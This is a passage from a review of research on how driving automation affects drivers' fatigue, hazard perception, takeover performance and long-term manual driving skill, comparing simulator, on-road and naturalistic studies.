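In *Driving performance, sleepiness, fatigue, and mental workload throughout the time course*, Kaduk, Roberts and Stanton (2020) had 52 participants each drive a simulator in one daytime and one night-time session, first by hand, then with automation, then by hand again. The standard deviation of the steering-wheel angle, a measure of how much a driver turns the wheel back and forth, was about 12% higher after the automation (287.11 against 255.73). Participants were also sleepier and more fatigued. The deterioration was greater at night, which is consistent with sleepiness as the cause, since a driver's skill is the same at night as during the day.

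Some of the 12% may be due to time in the simulator, as with the weaving in the German study. Kaduk and colleagues also found that questionnaire answers did not correlate with driving performance. This weakens the case that tiredness is the whole explanation, and it means that a driver who feels fit to take over may not be.

Showing that automation itself tires people, beyond the effect of the drive's length, requires a comparison with manual driving. UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, compared automated and manual groups, some short of sleep and others tested after about an hour's driving. Portron and colleagues, citing the journal article on this work, report that signs of fatigue appeared sooner under automation.

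Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, studied 50 minutes of Level 3 driving in a simulator. When participants had nothing else to do, about 80% showed signs of sleepiness and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. They were more fatigued than when they drove manually or did a memory task during automation. Lack of steering practice is unlikely to explain the difference between the two automated conditions, since participants steered in neither. In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Merging psychology and technology*, Coyne (2025) found that fatigue came in a series of peaks with brief recoveries. If so, how well a driver takes over depends partly on whether the request arrives at a peak, which may be one reason why crashes in the French experiment did not increase steadily with time.

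### How long drivers take to settle

The takeover continues after the driver presses the button, until they are driving steadily again. Researchers call this period the stabilisation time. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined data from two simulator experiments on city roads. Speed and weaving settled within eight to ten seconds, but heart rate and skin conductance, which rise with stress, took longer.

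Other estimates of recovery time vary widely. In a study that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, drivers on German motorways steadied their driving within five seconds. When another team asked people to say "stable" once they felt in full control, average times in three experiments ranged from 11.5 to 28.7 seconds. Gruden and colleagues describe an experiment in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after the takeover. The studies differ in what they count as steady and in how difficult they make the situation. Following distance can also take longer to recover than steering. In the German convoy study, it took about 10 km to return to its earlier level.

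In the Volvo study, drivers had roughly six to eight seconds between switching off the automation and reaching the first cone, slightly less than the settling period of eight to ten seconds that Gruden and colleagues measured. The small increases in speed and sideways force may therefore have come from the end of that period. Both are after-effects, and they might not have appeared if the hazard had come later.

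### From minutes to months

Experiments with 5 to 60 minutes of automation cover the length of many real journeys, so they can show what state a driver is likely to be in at the end of one. Their results can't be scaled up to estimate the effect of a year's use, because tiredness clears between journeys and people learn. In the Volvo study, an extra 9.5 minutes of automation added 0.52 seconds to the takeover. At that rate, 100 hours of automation would add more than five minutes, which is absurd.

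Practice can also improve parts of the takeover. On their second drive, the French students braked less violently and changed lane sooner, although they crashed about as often as on the first. Pipkorn and colleagues expect regular users to stop fumbling with the buttons. After a year of daily use, a driver might handle the takeover procedure perfectly but have lost some ability to steer through a skid, because using the system gives practice only at the takeover.

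No experiment that lasts an afternoon can detect such a loss. Even researchers who study long-term users could mistake ordinary tiredness for lost skill if they test drivers straight after an hour of automated motorway driving.

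## The Macquarie study: recognising hazards during automated driving

The convoy and takeover experiments mainly measured how people steer, brake and keep their distance. The commuter in the fog also has to notice that the traffic ahead is braking, and research on skill retention suggests that this ability fades faster than steering. In 2025, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney reported that people recognised hazards later when the car was driving itself, even though they felt more aware of the road.

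### What hazard perception is and how researchers test it

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) defines hazard perception as the ability to detect, evaluate and respond to events on the road that are likely to lead to a crash. For example, a driver coming up behind a stopped bus has to know to look at the front of the bus, predict that a passenger may step out from there, and slow down in time. Experienced drivers anticipate more than new ones do, according to a doctoral thesis (He, 2020). This suggests that people learn the skill through practice and could lose it without practice.

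In the simplest tests, people watch a road scene and press a button when they see a hazard. In a typical prediction test, a video stops just before something happens and the viewer says what comes next. Goodge, Pollick and Brewster used a prediction task in *Can You Hazard a Guess?* to measure how much other activities in a partly automated car interfere with a driver's awareness of the road. Other researchers use eye-tracking glasses to record when a driver first looks at a hazard, or a simulator to record when the driver brakes or steers. These methods can give different answers, because a driver may look at a pedestrian in time and still brake late.

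### The Macquarie experiment

George Nasser, Ben Morrison and their colleagues had participants travel about six kilometres in a driving simulator, which takes about seven minutes at 50 km/h, in automated and manual modes. Some hazards came with a clue, such as another vehicle with its indicators on, while others were surprises, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign. The researchers measured how far the car travelled before the driver reacted, and asked participants to rate their own situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is around them and what is likely to happen next.

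With automation on, the car travelled further before drivers reacted to either kind of hazard. Drivers using automation also rated their situation awareness higher than manual drivers did. Downes (2025) calls the difference in hazard recognition significant in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, the university's account of the experiment, but gives neither its size nor the number of participants. The size matters because, at 50 km/h, an extra 14 metres is a delay of about one second, while an extra two metres is a delay of about a seventh of a second.

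The delay occurred both for hazards with a clue and for surprise hazards, which suggests a general cause, such as less attention to the road or slowness to act. If automation had only made people worse at predicting, the delay should have occurred mainly for hazards with a clue, because nobody can predict a pedestrian hidden by a sign.

Measuring reactions in metres also means that some of the difference could be due to the car's speed. A manual driver who eases off the accelerator on seeing an indicator covers less ground in the same reaction time than a driver in an automated car, which may hold its speed.

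Nasser's explanation is that drivers come to trust the car and pay less attention to what it is doing, so they lose awareness of the driving situation without noticing. Another possibility is that driving by hand reminds people of what they have missed, for example when they have to brake suddenly, while a car that drives smoothly gives few such reminders. Drivers who feel fully aware have little reason to look harder. Their poor judgement of their own state is consistent with the Leeds car-following study and Kaduk and colleagues' experiment, where drivers' self-reports did not match their driving.

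As a worst case, Nasser cites a fatal crash in the United States in 2016. A Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, and did not intervene when the system failed to respond to a truck crossing the road. The driver failed to supervise the system, but that gives no reason to think he would have missed the truck if he had been driving manually.

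The experiment is part of a larger project on skill decay in safety-critical work, according to Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk*. But a six-kilometre drive is too short to cause skill decay. The researchers propose better displays that continuously show what the system is doing and where its limits are. These would help drivers whose attention or expectations are at fault, but would do little to restore a lost skill.

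### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

Lee and colleagues measured when drivers looked at a hazard and when they acted. They recruited 48 regular drivers aged 25 to 63 for the University of Leeds simulator. Each person made four drives of about nine minutes on a city road with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit, driving by hand and with hands-off Level 2 automation, each in daylight and in the dark. Every drive had six events. In three, a pedestrian crossed or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. In the other three, the pedestrian stopped just short of the road or the car waited. The researchers told participants that the automation could not detect hazards and that they would have to take over to avoid a collision.

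In five of the six events, drivers first looked at the hazard about equally early with and without automation. In the sixth, they looked earlier with automation, which the researchers think was probably chance. The drivers' reactions clearly differed between the two conditions, however. The table shows when drivers first braked or steered, relative to the moment the hazard became real.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Level 2 automation |
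|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 9 to 14 metres during the delays of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. Drivers also took fewer precautions with automation on. The researchers' statistical model implies that when a pedestrian on the left stopped at the kerb after dark, a typical driver would brake or steer about 23% of the time when driving by hand, but only about 6% of the time with automation.

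Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have waited for the car to act, despite the warning, or needed extra time to return their hands to the wheel. Drivers who crashed in the Level 2 experiment on the Volvo test track gave the first explanation. The instructions may also have contributed, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible and braking switched it off. Braking for a pedestrian who might not step out therefore went against the instructions.

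These results suggest another explanation for the Macquarie findings. The drivers using automation may have seen the hazards as early as the manual drivers but acted later. Reaction times alone cannot show whether a driver was slow to recognise a hazard or slow to act on it.

### Forty minutes of watching

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested how well people supervise an automated car over 40 minutes rather than nine. They expected a vigilance decrement, a decline in performance when people watch for rare events over a long period. Twenty-two young adults sat in a simulated automated car and looked at vehicles stopped at junctions. They had to press a button on the steering wheel if a vehicle had stopped in a dangerous position, which the automation could not detect.

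Over the 40 minutes, the number of hazards that drivers caught fell by 30%, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also tended to react more slowly over time, and afterwards described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

Since everyone used automation, the experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from automation rather than from 40 minutes of looking for badly parked cars. The same team later compared automated with manual driving over 40 minutes. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, overall hazard perception did not differ significantly, but it deteriorated more during Level 2 driving. Drivers increasingly pressed the button for harmless vehicles and became worse at telling them from dangerous ones. Automation therefore probably accounts for only part of the 30%.

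Another follow-up tested whether performance declines because drivers get bored, in which case giving them more to do should help, or because the effort of watching wears them out, in which case it should make things worse. Sixty drivers, mostly students, watched for dangerously stopped cars that appeared out of fog every two or four seconds, either alternating between the left and right of the road or switching sides unpredictably. They detected fewer hazards when the cars appeared more often and when they could not predict the side, which favours the effort explanation. Rice Magazine reports that accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over the drive. Even in the first ten minutes, the success rate was at most about 88%, and most of the decline came between the first and second ten minutes. False alarms also fell, so some people may have become more reluctant to press the button.

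This explanation differs from the passive fatigue that Saxby and colleagues described, but both may occur in real cars. A Level 2 driver who monitors carefully may tire from the effort, while one who doesn't may get bored. Rest should help in either case.

The figures are a poor guide to an ordinary commute, where hazards are usually rarer, last longer and come with more clues. In the follow-up, each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second, and the dangerous ones stuck out only 38 centimetres into the lane. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between classic vigilance experiments and driving vigilance tasks, and major differences between simulator and on-road studies.

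*Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies for Britain's Department for Transport, concludes that drivers are less attentive and less aware of the situation under Level 2 than when driving by hand. Yet Lee and colleagues say that simulator studies have generally found no major difference in hazard perception between the two. The findings are compatible if drivers can be much less attentive and still spot a conspicuous pedestrian on a short drive. Their inattention would then lead them to miss hazards on longer drives or when the hazards are less obvious, or to respond more slowly.

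### Driving assessors in a traffic jam

Experts may behave differently. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) studied eight professional driving assessors, who train new examiners, in real traffic jams in the Netherlands. The team came from universities in Eindhoven and Delft and from CBR, the Dutch driver-testing organisation that employs the assessors. An automated lane-keeping system is a Level 3 system for motorways, so the assessors were free to look away from the road.

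The car was another Wizard of Oz vehicle. Each assessor sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead, while a professional driver drove from the front. The main part of the session lasted 73 minutes on average, and the assessors thought aloud throughout.

They mostly kept watching the road. They described checking their mirrors, keeping track of the space around the car and looking for the reason behind each takeover request. They also took back control 43 times without a request, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up other traffic. Cameras inside the car showed only a few lapses, such as one assessor briefly checking a phone.

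This shows that people can stay attentive under automation, but there are several reasons not to expect it of most drivers. One assessor attributed his alertness to a habit of the job, and another acknowledged that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often. Thinking aloud and frequent interruptions may also have kept the assessors alert. Together, the eight assessors had 88 takeover requests and 43 voluntary takeovers in just under ten hours, or about one change of control every four and a half minutes. Greenlee's drivers had no comparable interruptions during their 40 minutes.

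The Dutch experiment does not directly contradict the Macquarie result, because the researchers did not time reactions to hazards or compare the assessors with manual drivers. Most of the evidence is what the assessors said, and the Macquarie drivers also believed they were highly aware of the road. The assessors' voluntary takeovers are better evidence, because Lee's drivers mostly failed to act before the car asked them to under automation. The researchers used a large language model to sort the transcripts into themes, then checked the quotations against the recordings, which guards against invented quotations but not overlooked themes.

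### Hazard perception once the automation is off

All these experiments tested people while the automation was on or just after it had handed back control. They show that drivers under automation tend to respond later and, over a long drive, to miss more hazards, but not that the same people would be worse at recognising hazards while driving by hand the next day.

Some of the disadvantage lasts beyond the takeover. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds after taking control to look at the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. This after-effect is dangerous if a hazard appears during that time. Habits could last longer, such as drivers taking long glances away from the road even after losing their lane-keeping assistance, or pilots no longer cross-checking their instruments. Someone with such a habit may still do well on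 a hazard test, because a test prompts people to look.

Lasting loss of skill is plausible, particularly for drivers who use Level 3 and stop watching the road. Level 2 drivers still have to watch for hazards, but Lee's results suggest that they practise only part of the skill. They look at a pedestrian as early as manual drivers do, but less often slow down in case the pedestrian steps out. After several years, they might take longer to respond to a pedestrian they have seen. Nobody has shown that this happens, and drivers who still do some of their city driving by hand would keep practising the whole skill.

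No published study, even one without a baseline from years earlier, appears to have compared long-term users of automation with similar non-users on the same hazard perception test with the automation off. The Department for Transport's review calls for longitudinal studies of how drivers' behaviour changes, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues leave open whether prolonged reliance on Level 3 automation would degrade skills.

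In a $140,000 project running through 2026, University of Massachusetts researchers are studying how driver assistance affects how well drivers anticipate hazards. They are combining existing data with simulator experiments on where drivers look and how they respond to hazards, and plan to develop training from the results. The project description does not mention testing long-term users with the assistance switched off.

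## Driving studies that lasted days or weeks

Most of the experiments described so far gave each person an hour or less of automation on a single day. Habits take repetition to form, and skills take far longer than an hour to fade, so a few researchers have brought the same drivers back over several days or lent them an automated car for weeks. Repeated drives can show whether takeovers get better or worse with experience. Some of the researchers also tested how people drove afterward without automation.

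### A week of commuting in a Level 3 car

In 2019, Large, Burnett and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, an experiment on how drivers' behaviour in a Level 3 car changes over a working week. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, paid for it. The researchers call it the first simulator study to give people repeated, complete journeys at Level 3 and let them do what they liked on the way. Fifty-two people started and 49 finished; the other three dropped out with simulator sickness. Most worked or studied at the university. Their average age was 32, the oldest was 64, and all had been driving regularly for more than two years.

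Each participant made the same simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days, sitting in an Audi TT in front of a curved screen. The researchers told them that the car could do all the driving but might ask them to take over with appropriate notice, and invited them to bring whatever they would want on such a journey. Participants drove by hand for about five minutes, from a residential street through countryside to a dual carriageway, where they could hand over control with a spoken command. About 20 minutes later, the car prompted them to prepare to drive, and 50 seconds after that it gave them ten seconds to resume control. They then drove by hand for another five minutes into a city.

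On the fourth day, the car met bad weather, which The Press and Journal describes as heavy fog. The car sounded an urgent alarm and gave only the ten-second notice. This resembles the situation of the commuter in the fog, except that traffic was sparse and nobody had to change lane.

More than 80% of participants used their phones during the automated stretch, while others read, worked on laptops or occasionally slept. On Monday they spent almost 70% of the time looking at their phones, reading or other distractions, and about a third looking at the road. By Friday they spent over 80% of the time looking at the distractions and under 20% looking at the road. The RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019) reports that they increasingly spent the 60-second warning before the handover casually putting their things away rather than getting ready to drive. On Friday some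 took hold of the wheel only after the car had handed back control. At the end of the week, nearly half still had to look down to check that their feet were on the right pedals, according to The Press and Journal.

These changes in habit count as behavioural adaptation. Steering improved over the same five days. The researchers analysed the first ten seconds of manual driving after each handover. On Monday, the average car drifted more than two metres to the left of its lane's centre, reaching its furthest point after three seconds, and was still not back in its lane after ten. On Tuesday and Wednesday, it again crossed the lane marking but returned within about eight seconds. On Thursday and Friday, it stayed in its lane but was still 0.5 to 0.8 metres off centre. Weaving over the ten seconds, measured by SDLP, was also greatest on Monday and least on Thursday. The RAC Foundation reports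 that speed also varied a great deal after scheduled handovers.

Some of the drift may have been deliberate. The automated car travelled in the right-hand lane, and British drivers are supposed to keep left unless they are overtaking, so drivers had a reason to move across after taking over. Large and colleagues rejected this explanation because the drivers went back towards the middle of their original lane. They think that people needed a few seconds to readjust to the controls. But a minority may still have changed lane without this being visible in the average, and if fewer people did so as the week went on, the average would look like better steering.

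### Why the emergency went well

Drivers kept closest to the centre of the lane on the day of the emergency, when they had the least warning. Large and colleagues suspect that the alarm raised the drivers' arousal and made them concentrate harder. The drivers' ratings fit this explanation. On Thursday they said the situation demanded much more of their attention than on other days, and that they had given it more attention than on Wednesday.

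Thursday's handover was also the drivers' fourth, and their steering had been improving since Monday. No group had an ordinary handover on Thursday, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the alarm from that of practice. Friday's handover was routine, and its SDLP did not differ detectably from Thursday's, which favours practice as the explanation. However, the drivers still rated Friday as more demanding than the first three days, so some of the extra alertness may have lasted overnight.

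If arousal does explain part of the result, then the weaving earlier in the week came partly from a lack of effort, because a driver who steers better when frightened has not lost the ability to steer. Failing to check mirrors need not mean lost skill either. Half of the participants had a display that told them to look for hazards before taking control. In the emergency, about 36% of them checked both side mirrors, whereas nobody in the other half checked the right-hand mirror and fewer than 4% checked the left. The display could not have restored a lost skill in ten seconds, but it could have interrupted a habit. It did not clearly improve the driving that followed.

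With another display, which showed the condition of the car's sensors during the automated stretch, drivers looked at the road and put a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner. That is a large difference when the whole warning lasts ten seconds.

The experiment shows little about manual skill outside the takeover. Every journey began with about five minutes of manual driving, which could have served as a baseline, but the researchers compared the handovers only with one another. No group drove by hand all week. People who have never used a simulator steer it badly at first, so some of the improvement probably came from getting used to it. The participants had only about 100 minutes of automation in total, and they steered by hand before and after it every day. The researchers included the last five minutes of manual driving partly so that people would "re-calibrate" before leaving the building,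 which suggests that they expected a short after-effect. They did not measure whether it had worn off by then.

### Four sessions with assistance systems

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) examined whether people respond worse to emergencies as they grow used to a system. Earlier experiments had found slow reactions under automation, for which there are two competing explanations. Drivers may come to rely on the system, in which case their reactions should get worse with use, or they may not yet understand what it can and cannot do, in which case their reactions should improve.

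The researchers divided 48 drivers from the Washington area into four groups of 12. One group drove an ordinary simulated car. Another had lane-keeping assistance, which vibrated the seat when the car came near the edge of its lane and gently steered it back if it crossed the line. A third had cooperative adaptive cruise control, which held 40 mph (64 km/h) and stayed half a second behind slower vehicles. The fourth had both systems. Everyone drove an 18.5-mile loop four times over roughly two weeks, and each drive took about 25 minutes.

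In the first session, all four groups looked through the windscreen about equally often. In later sessions, the drivers with cruise control looked ahead more than the others and inside the car less, probably because they no longer had to check their speed. They also scanned the scene as widely as everyone else. The Nottingham drivers did the opposite, but they were free to read at Level 3, whereas the American drivers had to keep watching the road and, with lane-keeping assistance, still did most of the steering.

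Looking ahead is only a sign of attention. Lee and colleagues' Level 2 drivers looked at hazards as early as manual drivers and still braked later, so the best evidence on safety should come from the emergencies. In the first and last sessions, either a deer ran across the road or a barrel rolled off a truck, and each driver met each event once. The numbers of drivers who crashed, out of 12 in each group, were:

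| Group | First session | Fourth session |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 11 | 9 |
| Lane-keeping assistance | 9 | 11 |
| Cruise control | 11 | 9 |
| Both systems | 12 | 8 |

None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance. The emergencies were also too hard to reveal much about whether drivers' reactions had declined, because drivers crashed in 80 of the 96. Those who crashed were travelling only 0.3 mph slower in the last session than in the first. The group without assistance also crashed less in the fourth session, so drivers may have learned to be wary of the roadside. The drivers with lane-keeping assistance alone were less likely to brake than the rest in both sessions, and the researchers could not explain why.

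The experiment did not test whether manual driving changed after people got used to the assistance, because it stayed on in all four sessions, including during the emergencies. The researchers call the results "optimistic", which is fair as a finding about where people look.

### Taking lane keeping away again

Miller's lane-keeping experiment, which Miller and Linda Ng Boyle published as a journal article in 2019, did test this. Miller randomly assigned 48 participants, aged 25 to 54, to a lane-keeping group or a manual group. Each participant made eight simulated drives of about 20 minutes, spread over three days within a week, following another car at about 50 mph (80 km/h) along a winding two-lane road.

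Everyone drove by hand in the first two drives, and in the second they also did touchscreen tasks such as tuning the radio or dialling a number. The tasks continued in the third to sixth drives, when the lane-keeping group controlled only their speed while a system did all the steering. That group steered for themselves again in the seventh and eighth drives, doing the tasks only in the seventh. The manual group followed the same schedule but steered throughout.

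The table shows how each group changed between comparable drives. The percentages for weaving and time to collision come from the coefficients of Miller's statistical models. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the one in front if both kept their current speeds, so a lower figure means a smaller safety margin.

| Change | Lane-keeping group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Weaving (SDLP), with screen tasks, drive 2 to drive 7 | up 16% | down 9% |
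| Weaving (SDLP), no tasks, drive 1 to drive 8 | up 4% | down 13% |
| Time to collision, with screen tasks, drive 2 to drive 7 | down 43% | down 11% |
| Time to collision, no tasks, drive 1 to drive 8 | down 25% | down 11% |
| Average glance at the screen, drive 2 to drive 7 | 1.54 s to 1.90 s | 1.50 s to 1.50 s |

In the seventh drive, the lane-keeping group weaved more than before, most likely because they took longer glances at the screen. Both groups spent less total time looking at the screen per task than in the second drive, by similar amounts, so the lane-keeping group must have taken fewer, longer looks. The longest tenth of their glances lasted at least about three seconds, up from at least about 2.4 seconds before. At 50 mph, a car covers 67 metres in three seconds. Such long looks did no harm while the system steered, and the habit carried over into manual driving, at least for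 the next 20 minutes.

The eighth drive had no screen tasks, so long glances at the screen cannot explain the difference there. The lane-keeping group steered about as well as in their first drive. The gap between the groups was only just statistically significant, and it arose mainly because the manual drivers had improved. They had spent 80 more minutes steering this simulator than the lane-keeping group had. The lane-keeping drivers seem to have missed some practice at steering an unfamiliar machine, rather than lost a skill they already had. New drivers could miss the same kind of practice in a real car.

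The results for following distance are harder to attribute to missed practice, because the system never controlled speed, so both groups practiced that equally. The drivers with lane keeping let their safety margin shrink while the system was on, and it was still smaller when they steered for themselves. Drivers also followed more closely after the German convoy, but there the automation had set the gap. By the eighth drive, the difference between the groups had shrunk and narrowly missed statistical significance.

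The sixth, seventh and eighth drives took place in a single visit, with ten-minute breaks between them. The lane-keeping group had been without the system for about ten minutes when the seventh drive began and about 40 minutes when the eighth began. That is long enough for a brief after-effect to fade, but Miller did not bring the drivers back the next day or the next week to see whether the long glances had persisted. The manual drivers became steadier, probably because of the breaks and the extra days of practice, whereas in the German convoy study weaving rose in both groups over a single long drive.

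### Six weeks of Level 2 commuting

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which University of Utah researchers lent cars to 30 drivers for six to eight weeks. They chose people who had never used Level 2 automation and who commuted on a highway for at least 40 minutes a day. The cars were two Tesla models, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Cameras recorded the commutes, and the drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time. If they commuted five days a week, that is at least 14 hours of automation in six weeks, about eight times as much as in the Nottingham study.

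Before and after this period, each driver spent about five hours with a researcher, driving two interstate highways near Salt Lake City both by hand and with the automation on. One was straight and busy, and the other wound through mountains. This is the only study in this group that tested the same people's manual driving on real roads before and after weeks of use, but it measured their mental workload rather than their driving skill.

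A device on the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when the driving occupies them more. The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

| Road and mode | Before | After six to eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight highway, by hand | 431 | 419 |
| Straight highway, Level 2 | 476 | 439 |
| Mountain highway, by hand | 435 | 434 |
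| Mountain highway, Level 2 | 483 | 479 |

Drivers responded about 40 milliseconds more slowly in the button test with the automation on. Strayer and colleagues think that supervising the car took more effort than driving it, and that people may have paid more attention to the road as a result. After the weeks of commuting, the extra effort had shrunk on the straight highway but hardly at all on the mountain road. The researchers think drivers had begun to pay less attention to supervising the car when the road was easy. It could equally mean that drivers had become better at supervising and could do it just as well with less effort. The button test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not show whether anyone missed something on the road.

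The team also recorded the drivers' brain activity with scalp electrodes and found no effect of either automation or the weeks of practice. In their journal article on the experiment, *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) conclude that Level 2 did not leave drivers under-aroused or disengaged. However, a researcher sat in the car during these tests, and most people are probably more careful with one beside them.

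The recordings of the commutes, when drivers were alone, show more change. The cars had to warn drivers more often as the weeks went by, which suggests that drivers monitored the system less strictly. Drivers also did more things unrelated to driving, but this increased both with the automation on and in manual driving. Strayer and colleagues therefore doubt that over-reliance on the system was the direct cause. Drivers may have grown comfortable in the borrowed car. But a habit that began under automation and spread to manual driving, as Miller's long glances did, would produce the same pattern. The Utah study can't show which explanation is right because it had no group that borrowed the same cars and drove them by hand for six weeks.

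The automation did not affect the commuters' fidgeting or signs of fatigue compared with manual driving, whereas idle drivers in the simulator experiments quickly became sleepy. The commuters could choose when to use the system, and they used it less when the driving was demanding. They may also have driven at times of day, and for lengths of time, that did not tire them much.

The study provides little evidence about manual skill. After six to eight weeks, the drivers responded to the vibrations almost as quickly as before when driving by hand. This suggests that manual driving had not become noticeably harder for them, since less automatic steering would probably have required more concentration and slowed their responses. The researchers did not analyse lane keeping, following distance or reactions to hazards in the manual drives, so they could have missed a small decline in any of these.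 Some manual drives also came after only a short stop following an automated one, so even an immediate decline in steering could have been an after-effect of automation rather than a loss of skill.

### Repeated use on public roads

The Nottingham drivers used Level 3 in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, describe a study by Metz and colleagues (2025) in which people repeatedly used a prototype Level 3 car on real roads. With experience, drivers better understood what the car could and could not do, accepted it more readily and felt safer in it. Their overall trust did not increase, whereas in Nottingham trust rose over the week. How drivers adapted also depended on the type of road and the conditions in which the system operated. Metz and colleagues recommend a structured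 period in which people get to know a system before they rely on it.

The on-road result is a reason not to assume that trust always grows with use. But the study examined drivers' understanding and attitudes and, as Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios describe it, included no before-and-after test of manual driving. The same is true of Muslim and Itoh's (2021) month-long study of a collision-avoidance system, which Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also summarise. Drivers in that study understood the system better and responded better to it after long use, but skill at using the system could improve while other skills decline.

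Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected a much larger set of real takeovers: 16,446 from 364 drivers in everyday use, mostly in North America. About two-thirds involved the car's factory-fitted Level 2 system, and the rest involved openpilot, software that owners can add to their cars. Each clip includes video of the road and the car's speed, steering and braking for the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the automation switched off.

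In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. So, unlike in most experiments, drivers usually took over on their own initiative rather than in response to a request. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off, then rose.

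When a driver takes over because the gap to the car ahead is shrinking, the gap will shrink a little further while the brakes take effect. The same would happen to a skilled driver who had been driving by hand, so it is not evidence of poor skill. To tell whether automation had made the response worse, researchers would need to compare it with the same drivers' manual braking in similar situations before they started using the system.

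### Where the gap lies

The table sets out how much automation people used in each study, and how the researchers tested manual driving.

| Study | Automation per person | Test of manual driving | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and colleagues | About 100 minutes over five days | First ten seconds after each handover; no manual group | Steering after handover improved; drivers watched the road less |
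| Federal Highway Administration | About 100 minutes over two weeks | None after using the systems; a manual group for comparison | Drivers with cruise control looked ahead more; no clear change in crashes |
| Miller | 80 minutes within a week | Before, and about 10 and 40 minutes after; a manual group | Longer glances, more weaving and smaller safety margins |
| Strayer and colleagues | At least 14 hours over six to eight weeks | Before and after, but only mental workload; no manual group | Almost no change in manual driving; less effort when supervising on an easy road |
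| Metz and colleagues | Repeated drives | None described | Better understanding; no rise in trust |

Miller's study has the best design for detecting a change in manual driving, but its participants used automation for less than an hour and a half and were tested the same day. The Utah drivers had by far the most exposure to automation. They drove by hand before and after it, but the researchers didn't measure how well they drove. No published study appears to combine weeks or months of use with a proper test of manual driving and a comparison group.

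The Utah study could have filled part of this gap with little extra effort by recording lane position and following distance during the manual drives. Even so, eight weeks might have been too short to show a decline. In the 2025 meta-analysis of motor skills, people who had stopped practising took half a year or more to lose half of their gains. Under the simplifying assumption that skills fade at a steady proportional rate, they would lose about 18% of their gains in accuracy and 9% of their gains in speed after eight weeks. The Utah drivers still drove by hand for up to 30% of the time, so any loss would probably be much smaller, and hard to detect among 30 people. The lack of a visible decline after six weeks is therefore weak evidence of what happens after two years.

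Car data may allow researchers to study longer periods. Wang and Zhou extracted their clips from logs of whole drives, which should also include ordinary manual stretches. Researchers with logs of the same drivers over several years could check whether people weave more, follow more closely or brake later when driving by hand as their use of automation grows. They would have to account for drivers choosing when to switch it off. Someone who drives by hand only in heavy rain or on bad roads will appear to drive worse than before, even if their skill has not changed.

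## What drivers say about their own skill

Some drivers have used assistance systems for years, far longer than any of the experiments lasted. Nobody recorded how well they drove beforehand, so the quickest way to find out whether their driving has changed is to ask them. Their answers cannot prove that a skill has declined, but they can point to changes that researchers have not thought to test.

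### Sixty interviews in Australia

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios analysed one-hour telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers whose cars had at least three assistance functions, such as reversing cameras, blind-spot warnings, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The 33 women and 27 men were aged 19 to 78 and drove for an average of 6.3 hours a week, mostly in cities. They had been driving their current cars for between one month and ten years, 73% of them for less than two years. Some had hardly used the assistance functions.

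The researchers sorted the answers into four themes, one of which was the degradation of driving skills. Their published questions cover trust, safety, changes in how people used the systems and other drivers' mistakes, but none is directly about skill. Some drivers therefore probably raised the subject themselves, although a follow-up question may have prompted them. The paper does not report how many drivers raised it. One researcher coded all the answers, and the study did not measure anyone's driving.

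The summary of this theme mentions braking, steering and parking, but only four quotations support it. One is a warning that new drivers should learn without the systems. The other three are about parking aids. One participant's wife borrowed a car without a reversing camera and found that she could not reverse into a space as well as she used to. Another participant said that people get used to the parking alarm and can get into trouble in a car without one. A third participant could not imagine parking without a camera.

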